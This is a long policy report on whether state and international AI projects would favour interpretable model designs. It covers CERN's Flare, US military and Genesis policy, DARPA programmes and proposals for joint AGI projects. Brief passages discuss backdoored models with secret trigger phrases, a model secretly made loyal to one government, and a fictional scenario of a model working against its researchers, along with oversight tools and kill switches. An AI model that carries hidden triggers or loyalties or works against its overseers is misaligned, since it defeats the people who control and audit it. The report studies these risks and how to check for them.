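On 15 October 2026 CERN and the French AI company Mistral signed a statement of intent to build a foundation model, a large neural network that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The model will learn from billions of simulated proton collisions instead of text. CNA reports that it is named "Flare" and is meant to replace some of the specialised algorithms physicists now use. The partners have announced no budget or timetable and have no results yet.

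A detector records electrical signals, from which a chain of programs reconstructs particles. One program joins signals into tracks, another groups deposits of energy, and later ones classify the combination as an electron or something else. Neural networks already do some of these jobs, and CERN has used AI in the chain for about ten years. But according to CERN, Flare would learn across the whole chain, and could also flag unexpected signals and help evaluate future detectors.

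This could improve accuracy, because a separate program may discard a detail that a later one could have used. It could also save computing power, which will matter more after an upgrade due around 2030 increases the number of collisions tenfold. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025) predicts that adapting one trained model will take less computing power than training a new one for every task. The same review describes OmniJet, an earlier model that could both classify and generate jets, which are sprays of particles. Flare would therefore be the first of its kind only in covering much more of the chain.

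Past results give CERN good reason to expect an improvement. Mark Thomson, who became director-general in 2026, described the gains from AI as very large in an earlier interview with The Guardian, which Zougla reported in Greek. A physicist on ATLAS said her team was already doing better with its existing data than it had once expected to do with 20 times as much, and she credited much of this to AI.

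CERN is moving towards a more opaque design even though no company is threatening to take its customers. Rivalry may still play a part. Sascha Caron, a physicist at the Dutch institute Nikhef, argues in its *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie* that Europe must invest quickly in its own AI to remain a scientific leader. Mistral also wants to catch up with American and Chinese companies. But the tenfold increase in collisions would give CERN a reason to want Flare even if Europe had no competitors. CERN would also be taking its method from a commercial field that had already settled on large neural networks, much as ARIA came to rely on commercial models for its proofs.

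But mistakes could become harder to trace. If today's chain misidentifies an electron, a physicist can check the track and the energy deposit separately to find the step that went wrong. A single network might go from signals to particles without producing either. Its developers could train it to report tracks as well, but it might not have used those tracks to identify the particles. KultureGeek's *CERN et Mistral préparent Flare, une IA entraînée sur des collisions* warns that such a model could also copy errors in the simulation or miss anything unlike its training data.

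Physicists can still check the outputs, because in a simulated collision they know which particles were really there. If they simulate 10,000 electrons and Flare finds 9,600, its efficiency is 96 per cent. They can also count the other particles it mistakes for electrons. This is a much better test than anyone has for a chatbot's advice. But a model trained on a flawed simulation may do very well on more data from that simulation, so physicists also need tests on real collisions.

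Physicists can use the Z particle to check how often Flare recognises real electrons. The Z sometimes decays into two electrons whose combined energies and directions reveal its mass, which physicists know precisely. They can identify one electron by strict conventional rules and look for a second particle that gives the right mass with the first. After they correct for a small background of coincidences, the remaining second particles must be electrons, whether or not Flare recognises them. If Flare finds 93 per cent of these electrons instead of the 96 per cent it found in simulation, physicists can correct for the difference. They can't do this for a particle nobody has seen, so they would have to insert many kinds of artificial signal into the data and hope that a real one resembled something they had tried.

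CERN's AI strategy for 2026 to 2030 requires scientists to validate their models and understand the uncertainties, but it calls for interpretable results only "where required". CERN also expects AI to replace or retire existing methods, which could weaken the protection it gets from having two detectors. Suppose ATLAS and CMS both adopted Flare, each team got a false signal in 1 of every 100 cases, and half of those false signals came from a flaw in the shared model. Both teams would then make the same mistake about once in 200 cases instead of once in 10,000. They could guard against this by training separate models or by keeping the old algorithms running on a sample of collisions, but either would use some of the computing power and staff time that Flare is supposed to save.

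## Military and prestige pressure on state AI projects

CERN's treaty keeps it out of military work, but a state AI project would probably have the armed forces as one of its main customers. Although the United States has no single project of this kind, it buys and funds a great deal of AI. Its orders and budgets are better evidence of what officials want than general statements about trustworthy technology.

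### Orders to move faster

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made an early official call for a state project. The commission only advises Congress, but all 12 members approved the report. Their first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which they defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority a defence order can have. The recommendation doesn't specify what kind of system to build. Contracts with the leading companies would most likely have bought the kind those companies were already building.

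Two of the commissioners discussed the idea with Axios (2025), which described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, took a similar tone in its January 2026 AI strategy. The secretary told senior staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He didn't define alignment, but he put speed ahead of it whether he meant a match between a system's goals and what people want, as AI researchers do, or agreement between offices, as an official might.

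The strategy turns this preference into rules. The department must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and will make this a primary criterion when buying models. Officials will report every month on how fast projects deploy AI. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy uses the word "interpretable" once, to describe the results of a project on deterrence.

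The 30-day rule would put most interpretable designs at a disadvantage. A sparse network that needs hundreds of times as much computing power would always trail the newest models. A concept module like Steerling's could qualify, but only if a company that kept up with the leaders decided to include one. The rule would also leave little time to study a model before using it. Even the simple circuits in OpenAI's small sparse model took researchers about a day each to study.

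Programme managers must buy systems with standard interfaces, so that the department can replace one component without the main contractor's help. If a good interpretable model became available, this rule would lower the switching cost k in the earlier inequality.

The strategy also favors competition between small teams over central planning, and bases future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions. The department has no market rivals, but it is trying to create something like an internal market. A team that spent a year making its system easier to inspect would gain little on either measure.

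### Genesis and the companies' models

Civilian officials are also in a hurry. The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The White House order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's and describes a race for global dominance in technology. It gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform on one of them. The order covers data security in some detail, but it doesn't require models that people can inspect.

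Genesis relies heavily on companies. In December 2025, 24 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed agreements to support it (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*). By October 2026, 11 companies had promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). That is about eight times the $293 million in one of the programme's own funding competitions, which required large teams to include a private partner. These gifts make the companies' existing designs cheaper for government scientists to use, but provide no comparable help for alternative designs.

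The Department of Energy is also having its own model built. When it launched the effort in August, it promised "transparent" models (Department of Energy, 2026). According to the department's *About Genesis-Science-1*, a company called Arcee will build the first one on an accelerated schedule, and the department will release its weights and a technical report. When the model carries out a research task, the system will record its prompts, code changes, data and conclusions. People will approve decisions about safety and publication.

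This is a useful check, because another scientist could retrace the work and find a mistake. But the record wouldn't show how the weights led the model to choose one step over another. Arcee's largest earlier model is a "sparse mixture of experts", which means that only some parts of the network work on each piece of text. This differs from the sparsity in OpenAI's networks, and the parts in use are as hard to read as any others. The department's promise of transparency mostly addresses secrecy, which Rudin distinguished from complexity. The same is true of its deal with Reflection AI, which will supply open-weight models to the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026).

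POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* reports that the Department of Energy wants "explainable AI workflows" to be among the methods used to design and run nuclear facilities. Explanations may matter more in nuclear work because regulators have to be convinced that a reactor is safe. The same set of challenges includes halving the time it takes to deploy reactors, so the department expects explanations to help it go faster.

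### DARPA's explainable AI programme

The Pentagon has also paid for research into explainable AI. DARPA planned its programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The programme was meant for people who use AI rather than those who build it. For example, an intelligence analyst might need to know why a system had flagged some activity as suspicious, and someone sending out an autonomous vehicle would need to know when it was likely to fail.

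DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes two kinds of problem the agency set, which required systems to pick out events of interest from a mixture of media or learn to carry out simulated missions. Some research teams altered neural networks so that they learned features people could understand, and others built models with a readable structure from the start. A third approach left the original model alone and used its inputs and outputs to work out a simpler model that behaved roughly the same way. DARPA wanted future developers to have a range of options, from the most accurate to the easiest to explain. So a military agency funded interpretable designs as well as post-hoc methods.

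The programme tested its explanations on about 12,700 people, 1,900 of them under supervision, according to DARPA slides published by the National Academies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. In research on self-driving cars, letting people give the system advice increased their trust more than explanations alone did.

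*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports an experiment in which participants did a task alone, then with an AI that had learned by trial and error, and then with the same AI plus explanations. The explanations improved their understanding of the AI and their joint performance with it. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations, so practice alone is a less likely cause. They also had to correct some "impressively wrong" beliefs about how the AI worked.

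These studies show that explanations can make people better at using AI. They are weaker evidence that anyone understood the networks, because an explanation can improve a user's decisions without matching the computation that produced the answer. Aiming to increase trust makes this problem worse, since a convincing explanation can increase trust even if it is wrong.

The programme also had no power over what the armed forces bought. In January 2026 the Pentagon's main criteria for buying models were that they be new and free of ideological bias, and neither criterion requires a model to be explainable.

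### Interpretability as a research topic

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for another DARPA programme, on interpretability, AI control and resistance to attacks. The result was AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation and a federal centre for AI standards. DARPA argues in the programme's research guide, *AI Forge* (2026), that military users need AI they can understand and rely on in life-or-death situations, and that companies underfund the necessary research because it has no immediate commercial payoff.

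A state agency has identified research the market neglects and offered to pay for it, which is some of the best evidence that a project without market rivals would care more about interpretability. The agency wants methods that show which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress, which is a higher standard than making users trust a system.

But AI Forge would study the kind of models that companies already build. One of its interpretability challenges is to find out why an AI system failed after a long series of actions, without access to the model's internals. That would help an army that rents a model from a company and never sees the weights. DARPA says it wants to complement commercial work, and eight leading AI companies attended the workshop that settled the challenges. A separate challenge on control comes closer to changing the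 design, since its goal is models that recognise when they are uncertain and stop to ask for help, but such models could still be opaque.

The awards are also small. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) reports 15 challenges and awards of $750,000 to $3 million. One maximum award per challenge would cost $45 million, about 15 per cent of the Genesis competition's $293 million. The forum's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

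DARPA is trying a different design in a programme called CLARA, which combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists medical decisions, supply chains and operational planning as possible uses. People can read rules, as they could in Japan's logic programs, so they could inspect part of such a system. The programme will compare its prototypes with the best existing systems. If the prototypes do well, the Pentagon will have an alternative it helped create, but that alternative would still need buyers who valued being able to inspect it.

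### Why commanders may settle for control

In June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines these terms. A reliable system does what it should under given conditions, and a robust one keeps working in varied circumstances, including unexpected ones. A system is steerable if people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue chosen objectives, and controllable if they can monitor what it does and correct it.

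An opaque system could meet all four definitions. The definition of steerability comes closest to ruling one out because it mentions internal behaviour. But companies already shape their models' internal behaviour by training them on people's ratings, and they can do so without knowing what each weight does.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a move towards more cautious policy. Some of that caution concerns suppliers, as the memorandum requires that no company be able to switch off, weaken or substantially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A Chinese analysis of the memorandum from Fudan University cites the Council on Foreign Relations' view that this clause is a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum also calls for the most advanced models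 to be available "without delay", and tells agencies to look to commercial or open-source technology before developing their own.

Commanders can have good reasons to want control over an AI system without needing to interpret its internals. They already depend on pilots and soldiers whose thoughts they can't inspect, because training and experience show them roughly what to expect. They also have little time to read explanations. DARPA expects some military AI to act faster than people can oversee it, and nobody can read explanations for ten decisions a second. In the field, knowing when to use the system and how to stop it matters more than having each decision explained.

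Tests can provide some of this knowledge. If a system gets through 3,000 independent trials without failing, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. But this holds only if the trials resemble real use, and an enemy will look for situations the testers missed. A spy in the developer's team might also train the system to misbehave when given a secret phrase, which ordinary tests would almost never contain.

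An army has its own reasons to want AI systems it can inspect. The specialists who approve a system would benefit most, since they have months to examine it and may find a weakness before an enemy does. An AI project is more likely to choose an interpretable design if those specialists can reject a system and a board cannot waive their objections.

### China's other approach to AI

China's best-known AI companies build large language models, but its government has also backed a different approach. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who had spent many years in the United States. Zhu thinks an AI should learn as a child does, from little data and many kinds of tasks, rather than from enormous amounts of text. In 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated little girl that can set its own tasks, such as cleaning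 up spilled milk, according to values its designers gave it.

Zhu's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, took part in DARPA's explainable AI programme, where it represented scenes and tasks as structures of labelled parts. People might be able to read some of the reasoning and initial values of a system built this way. But Tong Tong is an agent, so a project that built a similar agent would give up the protection Bengio hopes to get from a system without goals.

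The institute is evidence that a government can fund a second paradigm despite rivalry with another country. Rivalry may even encourage it. The US-China commission describes large Chinese subsidies for AI and other industries, partly to make the country more self-sufficient. A design that needed less data and computing power would help China, which has trouble buying advanced chips. However, China has funded this approach in addition to large language models, much as DARPA funds CLARA while the Pentagon buys commercial models. Neither government has had to give up its leading opaque systems to pay for an alternative.

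### One Western project and the race with China

If the United States and its allies merged their AGI projects, the combined project would have no Western rivals. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that this would probably reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and governments could have restrained separate companies through regulation.

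A merger would also end some useful competition. Rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to show they are responsible by publishing safety research. If customers can tell which systems are safer, companies may compete on that too. Losing these incentives matters for interpretability because the leading companies publish much of their work on it.

Forethought is unsure how merging Western AI projects would affect the race with China. Pooling the West's computing power could give the United States a larger lead and more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and the Western project might lose time to bureaucracy. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to slow down, even with a larger lead.

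The inequality can be used to estimate how much this uncertainty matters. In the earlier example, a project with a 15 per cent yearly chance of losing to a rival would wait up to 5 months for the interpretable design. If a merger halved that chance, the project would wait up to 8 months. If China sped up enough to double it, the project would wait up to 3 months. Both figures are well below the 1.7 years it would wait if it had no rivals.

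Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It has little confidence in this view, and thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either one project or several matters more than the number of projects.

### Rivals, deadlines and secrecy

Political deadlines, secrecy and fear of a foreign rival often occur together in state projects, but each affects the choice of design differently.

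Fear of a rival makes officials less willing to wait, even if the rival is far behind. The Manhattan Project's leaders, for example, feared a German bomb that was never close to completion. A secure lead or an agreement that each side could verify would reduce this pressure. Officials who still feared a rival could accept a form of inspection that caused almost no delay, such as keeping a model's written reasoning readable, but they would find it much harder to accept the delay of developing a new paradigm.

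A state AI project could still face political deadlines after its rival had gone. A president who has announced a national mission wants results to show. Early in 2026, the head of the Genesis Mission, Darío Gil, promised them: "We're going to show quite a lot of results this year" (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). By October, the Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the programme's first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Meanwhile, Gil denied reports that his office had taken money from other research to pay for Genesis (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026).

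A deadline can rule out a design. Suppose the patient project without rivals has to give a public demonstration in nine months and would lose a tenth of the prize if it missed the date. A late interpretable design would be worth at most 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88, compared with 0.9 for the opaque one. The project would therefore reject any interpretable design that took longer than nine months, although without the deadline it would have waited up to 1.7 years. A minister could avoid this by moving the date or by asking for a demonstration of something else, such as a small model that people could fully interpret.

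The desire for prestige can favour a new design. Japan's wish to be known for original research was one reason its government chose logic programming. An American or Chinese leader might similarly want to be the first to present a powerful AI that people could understand. But it is much harder to show the public that a model is well understood than to show that it scores higher than another.

Secrecy affects how the project estimates danger. The Pentagon's strategy and the June memorandum both have classified annexes, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the new policy moves the testing of advanced models in-house, whereas the Biden administration relied on a civilian standards body. Military testers may be as competent as civilian ones, but they work for the organisation that wants to use the system. Forethought also expects a single project to leave fewer outsiders with the knowledge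 and motive to expose malpractice.

Suppose the opaque design has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but officials who hear no outside criticism put it at 4 per cent. If they correctly put the interpretable design's risk at 2 per cent, the longest delay they will accept falls from 1.7 years to 5 months. A 15 per cent yearly chance of losing to a rival would have the same effect, but a treaty with the rival would not correct the officials' underestimate. For that, the project would need independent inspectors with security clearances, access to the weights and the right to report to someone other than its director.

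## What plans for joint AI projects say about design

An international project could get independent inspectors more easily than a national one, because each member government could send experts who don't work for the project's director. Researchers and think tanks have published several plans for joint projects, with detailed rules on votes, money and security. But of the four main plans, only one would have the project develop a new kind of system.

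### Four plans

*Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a blueprint for a European institution that would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage proposes that companies and countries gradually merge their most advanced work into one civilian project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models its project on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers safeguards for a project run by the US government, but an international project could use them too.

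| Plan | Who would build the AI | What kind of system | Who or what would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | In-house teams and outside partners | New and existing designs, then larger versions of whatever works | Expert boards that advise the member countries |
| Brundage | Companies and countries together | Chosen after joint safety research | Tests each time computing power or ability grows by a set amount |
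| Forethought | One or more companies under contract | Not specified, but with much larger training runs | A two-thirds vote on when to deploy a model |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A US government project | Not specified | A board vote at each checkpoint |

The Centre for Future Generations comes closest to asking for an interpretable design. Its foundational programmes would include tools for understanding ordinary networks and new architectures with mathematical limits on their outputs. Later programmes would apply the successful methods at scale. Its blueprint reserves at least 25 per cent of computing and staff spending for foundational work, because the money might otherwise go to projects with quicker results. A quarter of the whole budget would be at least €7.5 billion, more than 100 times what ARIA originally committed to Safeguarded AI.

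The Centre expects most programmes to fail and would be satisfied if one in ten met its goal. If ten independent programmes each had a 10 per cent chance of success, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. The blueprint would also use "systems engineers" to coordinate algorithm researchers and chip engineers. This is meant to address the hardware lottery, in which researchers may not pursue an algorithm that no chip runs well, and engineers may not design a chip for an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

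Even so, the institution could spend its entire foundational budget on explaining opaque models, since the blueprint counts that as foundational work too. It would also have to improve Europe's competitiveness from its first day, which favours methods that already work. The blueprint gives Safeguarded AI as its example of a programme on verifiable architectures, but that programme has since cancelled its machine-learning phase.

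Brundage proposes that members first build secure chips and data centres, then do safety research together, and only then combine their resources to build much more capable AI. They would choose which system to scale up at that last stage. During the research stage, companies would try to break one another's models, and Brundage expects some architectures to withstand these attacks better than others. This could be a good way to choose a design, because companies would have a strong incentive to expose the faults in a competitor's. But it would favour an interpretable design only if the testers counted being unable to explain a model's behaviour as a fault. Brundage also doesn't propose stopping progress on existing models during the first two stages, so a new design would have to catch up with them.

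Hastings-Woodhouse would let the technical teams choose the design but require them to argue to a board of experts that the model is safe. A team would present this safety case before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it more access. Each time, the team could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The safety case might rest on a comprehensive understanding of the model's internals or on a formal proof.

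Teams would also report on their models each time computing power grew by a set factor. OpenAI's framework uses a factor of 2 and Google DeepMind's a factor of 6, so a hundredfold increase would trigger six reports under OpenAI's rule and two under Google DeepMind's.

A strict board could do more for interpretable designs than a research budget. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause. During a pause, the project would lose less time by trying another design. But Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if tests are inconclusive, the project may accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that an adversary will overtake it.

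Plans with no outside rivals also leave open whether a project would choose interpretable designs. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. In their summary, they say it would focus on safety but don't specify what kind of system it would build. The Future of Life Institute (2024) would put the largest training runs in one shared facility, which suggests it expects large runs to continue.

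The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* imagines a more definite choice. In its "slowdown" ending, researchers discover that the leading American company's best model is working against them, and the government transfers much of the other companies' computing power to that company. The company then returns to less capable models that reason in readable English but are still opaque inside. The scenario is fiction, but it fits the earlier argument that removing rivals may encourage readable reasoning more than it encourages new kinds of network. The discovery also seems to influence the company's choice at least as much as the transfer of computing power does.

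### Why distrust could pay for inspection

Unlike a single government, members of a joint project would have to worry that whoever trained the model had secretly made it loyal to one member, so that it would pass on the others' secrets or take that member's side in a crisis. Forethought's draft treaty says the rules for the AI's behaviour should prevent loyalty to any one country or person. But members would still need to know whether the builders had followed them, and ordinary tests might never trigger a hidden loyalty. If members could check the model's goals by reading its internals, they would not have to trust the builders. Every member except the one the model favoured would therefore have its own reason to pay for an interpretable design.

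The earlier inequality can show roughly how much longer this reason might make a member wait. Suppose a member puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent for the opaque design and 2 per cent for the interpretable one, as before. Suppose it also sees a 5 per cent chance that the opaque model would be loyal to someone else, against 1 per cent for the interpretable one, and considers a disloyal model worthless. At r = 5 per cent, it would wait up to 2.5 years for the interpretable design instead of 1.7. A member that saw no risk of catastrophe would still wait up to 10 months.

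An outside rival makes every delay more dangerous, but a member that distrusts its partners inside the project has a reason to accept delay. This is true even if the members disagree about how dangerous AI is.

The other founders need enough power to insist on inspection. Forethought's plan would give the United States, the member with the least to fear, 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. The other eight founders would share 15 per cent. But choosing the company would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could reject a company whose models they couldn't inspect. The draft treaty at the end of the plan leaves out the founders' separate vote. Without it, the United States could reach two-thirds with the support of countries that joined later.

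The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have another source of power, because the chip industry depends on their companies. Forethought suggests these countries could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if the United States tried to build AGI alone. They could make the same threat to get access to the model's internals.

### Cheaper answers to the same worry

Members might settle for shared control instead. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder part of the key, for example with Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is 7. The organisers hide it in the line y = 7 + 3x and give three members one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis, but one member can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use more complicated arithmetic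 on the same principle, so no member can take the model and use it alone.

Encrypting the model protects members from theft but not from a model with hidden loyalties. If the builders had made the model loyal to one country before encrypting it, the members would be protecting a model that worked against most of them.

Forethought would also let the leaders of every founding country shut down the project's data centres. These kill switches would limit the damage if someone noticed a disloyal model in time, but a leader could also use one by mistake or in a political quarrel. If each of nine leaders had a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year, the project would have a 17 per cent chance of being shut down that year. Better evidence about what the model was doing would make mistakes less likely, so kill switches would increase the value of interpretability. Forethought doubts that the United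 States would accept them and suggests that each founder might instead control only its own share of the chips.

Audits of the training process are a more serious alternative to an interpretable design. If inspectors from every member saw all the code and data, a builder would find it much harder to add a secret loyalty. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on this kind of check. It would halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. Some medium-sized training runs could still go ahead if American and Chinese inspectors, working on site with access to the code and data, approved them first. Inspectors could also rerun a computation to see whether the operator had described it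 honestly, and neither check would require them to understand the finished weights.

Such audits would have gaps. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words of training text, so inspectors would depend on software, perhaps including AI that one of the members had built. But audits would cause much less delay than a new design and would work with the models companies already know how to make. If audits and shared control reduced the member's estimate of hidden loyalty in the opaque model from 5 to 2 per cent, the longest delay it would accept would fall from 2.5 to 1.9 years, removing about three-quarters of its extra patience.

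Distrust can also make inspection harder, because tools that reveal a model's loyalties may reveal how to copy it. Brundage suggests dividing technical secrets among separate groups to limit the damage from any leak, but admits that too much division could leave outsiders unable to trust the project.

It therefore seems more likely that members who distrust each other would heavily audit an opaque model and increase funding for post-hoc interpretability than that they would switch to a new design. They would have a strong reason to switch only if they doubted the audits and a usable interpretable design already existed.

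### Voting for the familiar

Brundage worries that formal voting could push a joint project towards the lowest common denominator. A vote can turn each member's moderate caution into a strong group preference for proven designs. Suppose a design needs the approval of six of nine equal members, who decide independently. If each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a proven design and a 60 per cent chance of approving a new one, the proven design will pass 99 per cent of the time and the new one 48 per cent.

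The same rule could protect an interpretable design if the founders wrote it into the treaty. Opponents would then need six votes to remove the design. This is a reason to settle the design while governments are negotiating, though committing to a design before anyone knew whether it worked would be risky.

Members also want the money and computing hardware to come to their own countries. Forethought proposes putting half the computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The EU plans to spread its new AI data centres over at least seven member states, and Germany wants at least one, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). A government that has fought for a data centre may care more about where the chips are located than about what kind of AI runs on them.

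A European project might also face market rivals from the start. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* justifies the institution partly by Europe's lag behind the United States and China. The Centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* adds the prospect of a multi-trillion-euro market share. An institution with that aim would have commercial competitors, so it would fall outside this report's question.

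The Centre hopes that trustworthiness will be Europe's advantage, because hospitals and manufacturers hesitate to use AI they cannot rely on. If these buyers would pay enough for models they can inspect, competition could favour interpretable designs. However, the Deloitte figure the Centre cites is about whether organisations see AI's results as reliable, which they can judge without inspecting the model.

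### What the EU has funded

The European Commission has used the phrase "CERN for AI" for much more modest programmes. One is RAISE, a virtual institute meant to help scientists develop AI tools for their research (EURAXESS, *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27*). It has €107 million and operates as a network instead of a single laboratory (CADE, *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*).

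The largest programme would pay for computing power. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and hope to attract another €20 billion from private investors. But according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, only €1 billion of the EU's promised €5 billion is available now, and the rest depends on a budget that politicians have yet to agree on.

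By early December 2026 the EU had not chosen any sites for its AI gigafactories. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reported that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November that member states had asked for more time to arrange money and contracts. Bids for the largest sites are now due on 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

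The gigafactories would sell computing time without prescribing a kind of model, but their hardware could still influence which kind their customers build. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that the chips will be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. These companies' standard chips would probably run sparse networks less efficiently than dense ones.

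The European Commission was much more specific about design in its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train one large European model. *Turning strategy into action* (2026) asked for a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion weights. Steerling-8B, the largest of the interpretable language models described earlier, would have had to be 50 times bigger to qualify. The announcement suggested a mixture of experts, in which only part of the model is active at a time, as in Arcee's largest earlier model. It required the model to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. It also mentioned "trustworthy" AI but did not require that people be able to inspect the model.

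In June the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn. The Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) quotes Virkkunen's hope that Europe can "match the best while staying true to our values". The consortium gets up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year and will make its model openly available in all 24 official languages. As with the Department of Energy's models, this openness reduces secrecy but does not make the model less complex.

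This programme shows that a public funder can specify a design in advance, and this funder asked for size and performance. Because the programme is small and sits in a competitive market, it cannot show what a project without rivals would choose.

Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of playing with words. They attribute CERN's success partly to its treaty, its independence, its stable funding, its single main site and the researchers who move between CERN and their home countries. They don't find this model in the gigafactories or the EU's programmes for AI in science.

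None of these features determines what a laboratory builds, but two could make an unusual design more likely. Stable funding would let researchers wait longer for results, and independence from industry would make it easier to try something companies had rejected. But Hoos and Irgens also want the centre to restore Europe's technological sovereignty. To do that, it might well start by building its own version of the AI that Europe now buys from American companies.

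### Whether a treaty to halt AI would allow new designs

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would end the race more completely than any of the joint projects, possibly for decades. It would give researchers plenty of time to develop interpretable designs, but it would also restrict how they could use that time.

The treaty regulates training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and may use only methods on an official list. Smaller runs need no approval, but a separate ban on some kinds of research would still apply.

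That ban covers research, in any AI paradigm, that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to enforce. The notes to the treaty list brain-inspired AI and rule-based AI as possible targets. Scher and colleagues fear that a new paradigm might need far less computing power, so inspectors could no longer find dangerous projects by looking for large numbers of chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

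Most post-hoc interpretability should be allowed, since explaining a model does not make it more capable. Small experiments with sparse networks would probably be allowed too, but larger interpretable models would need approval. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word or word fragment. Steerling has 8 billion weights and was trained on a trillion words and fragments, so its training took about 5 × 10²² operations, which is inside the range that needs approval.

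The fully interpretable GPT-3-level model that Gao wants would probably need approval as well. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ordinary model of GPT-3's level would need about 4 × 10²⁰ operations after six years, and a sparse model that needed 100 to 1,000 times as many would take 4 × 10²² to 4 × 10²³. Its training method would also have to be on the official list, and either the United States or China could veto an addition.

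An interpretable system as capable as the best opaque ones would face the tightest restrictions, because developing it would require research on general abilities. The treaty's inspectors would have more reason to worry if it also needed little computing power, because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary hardware would be harder to detect than a large project.

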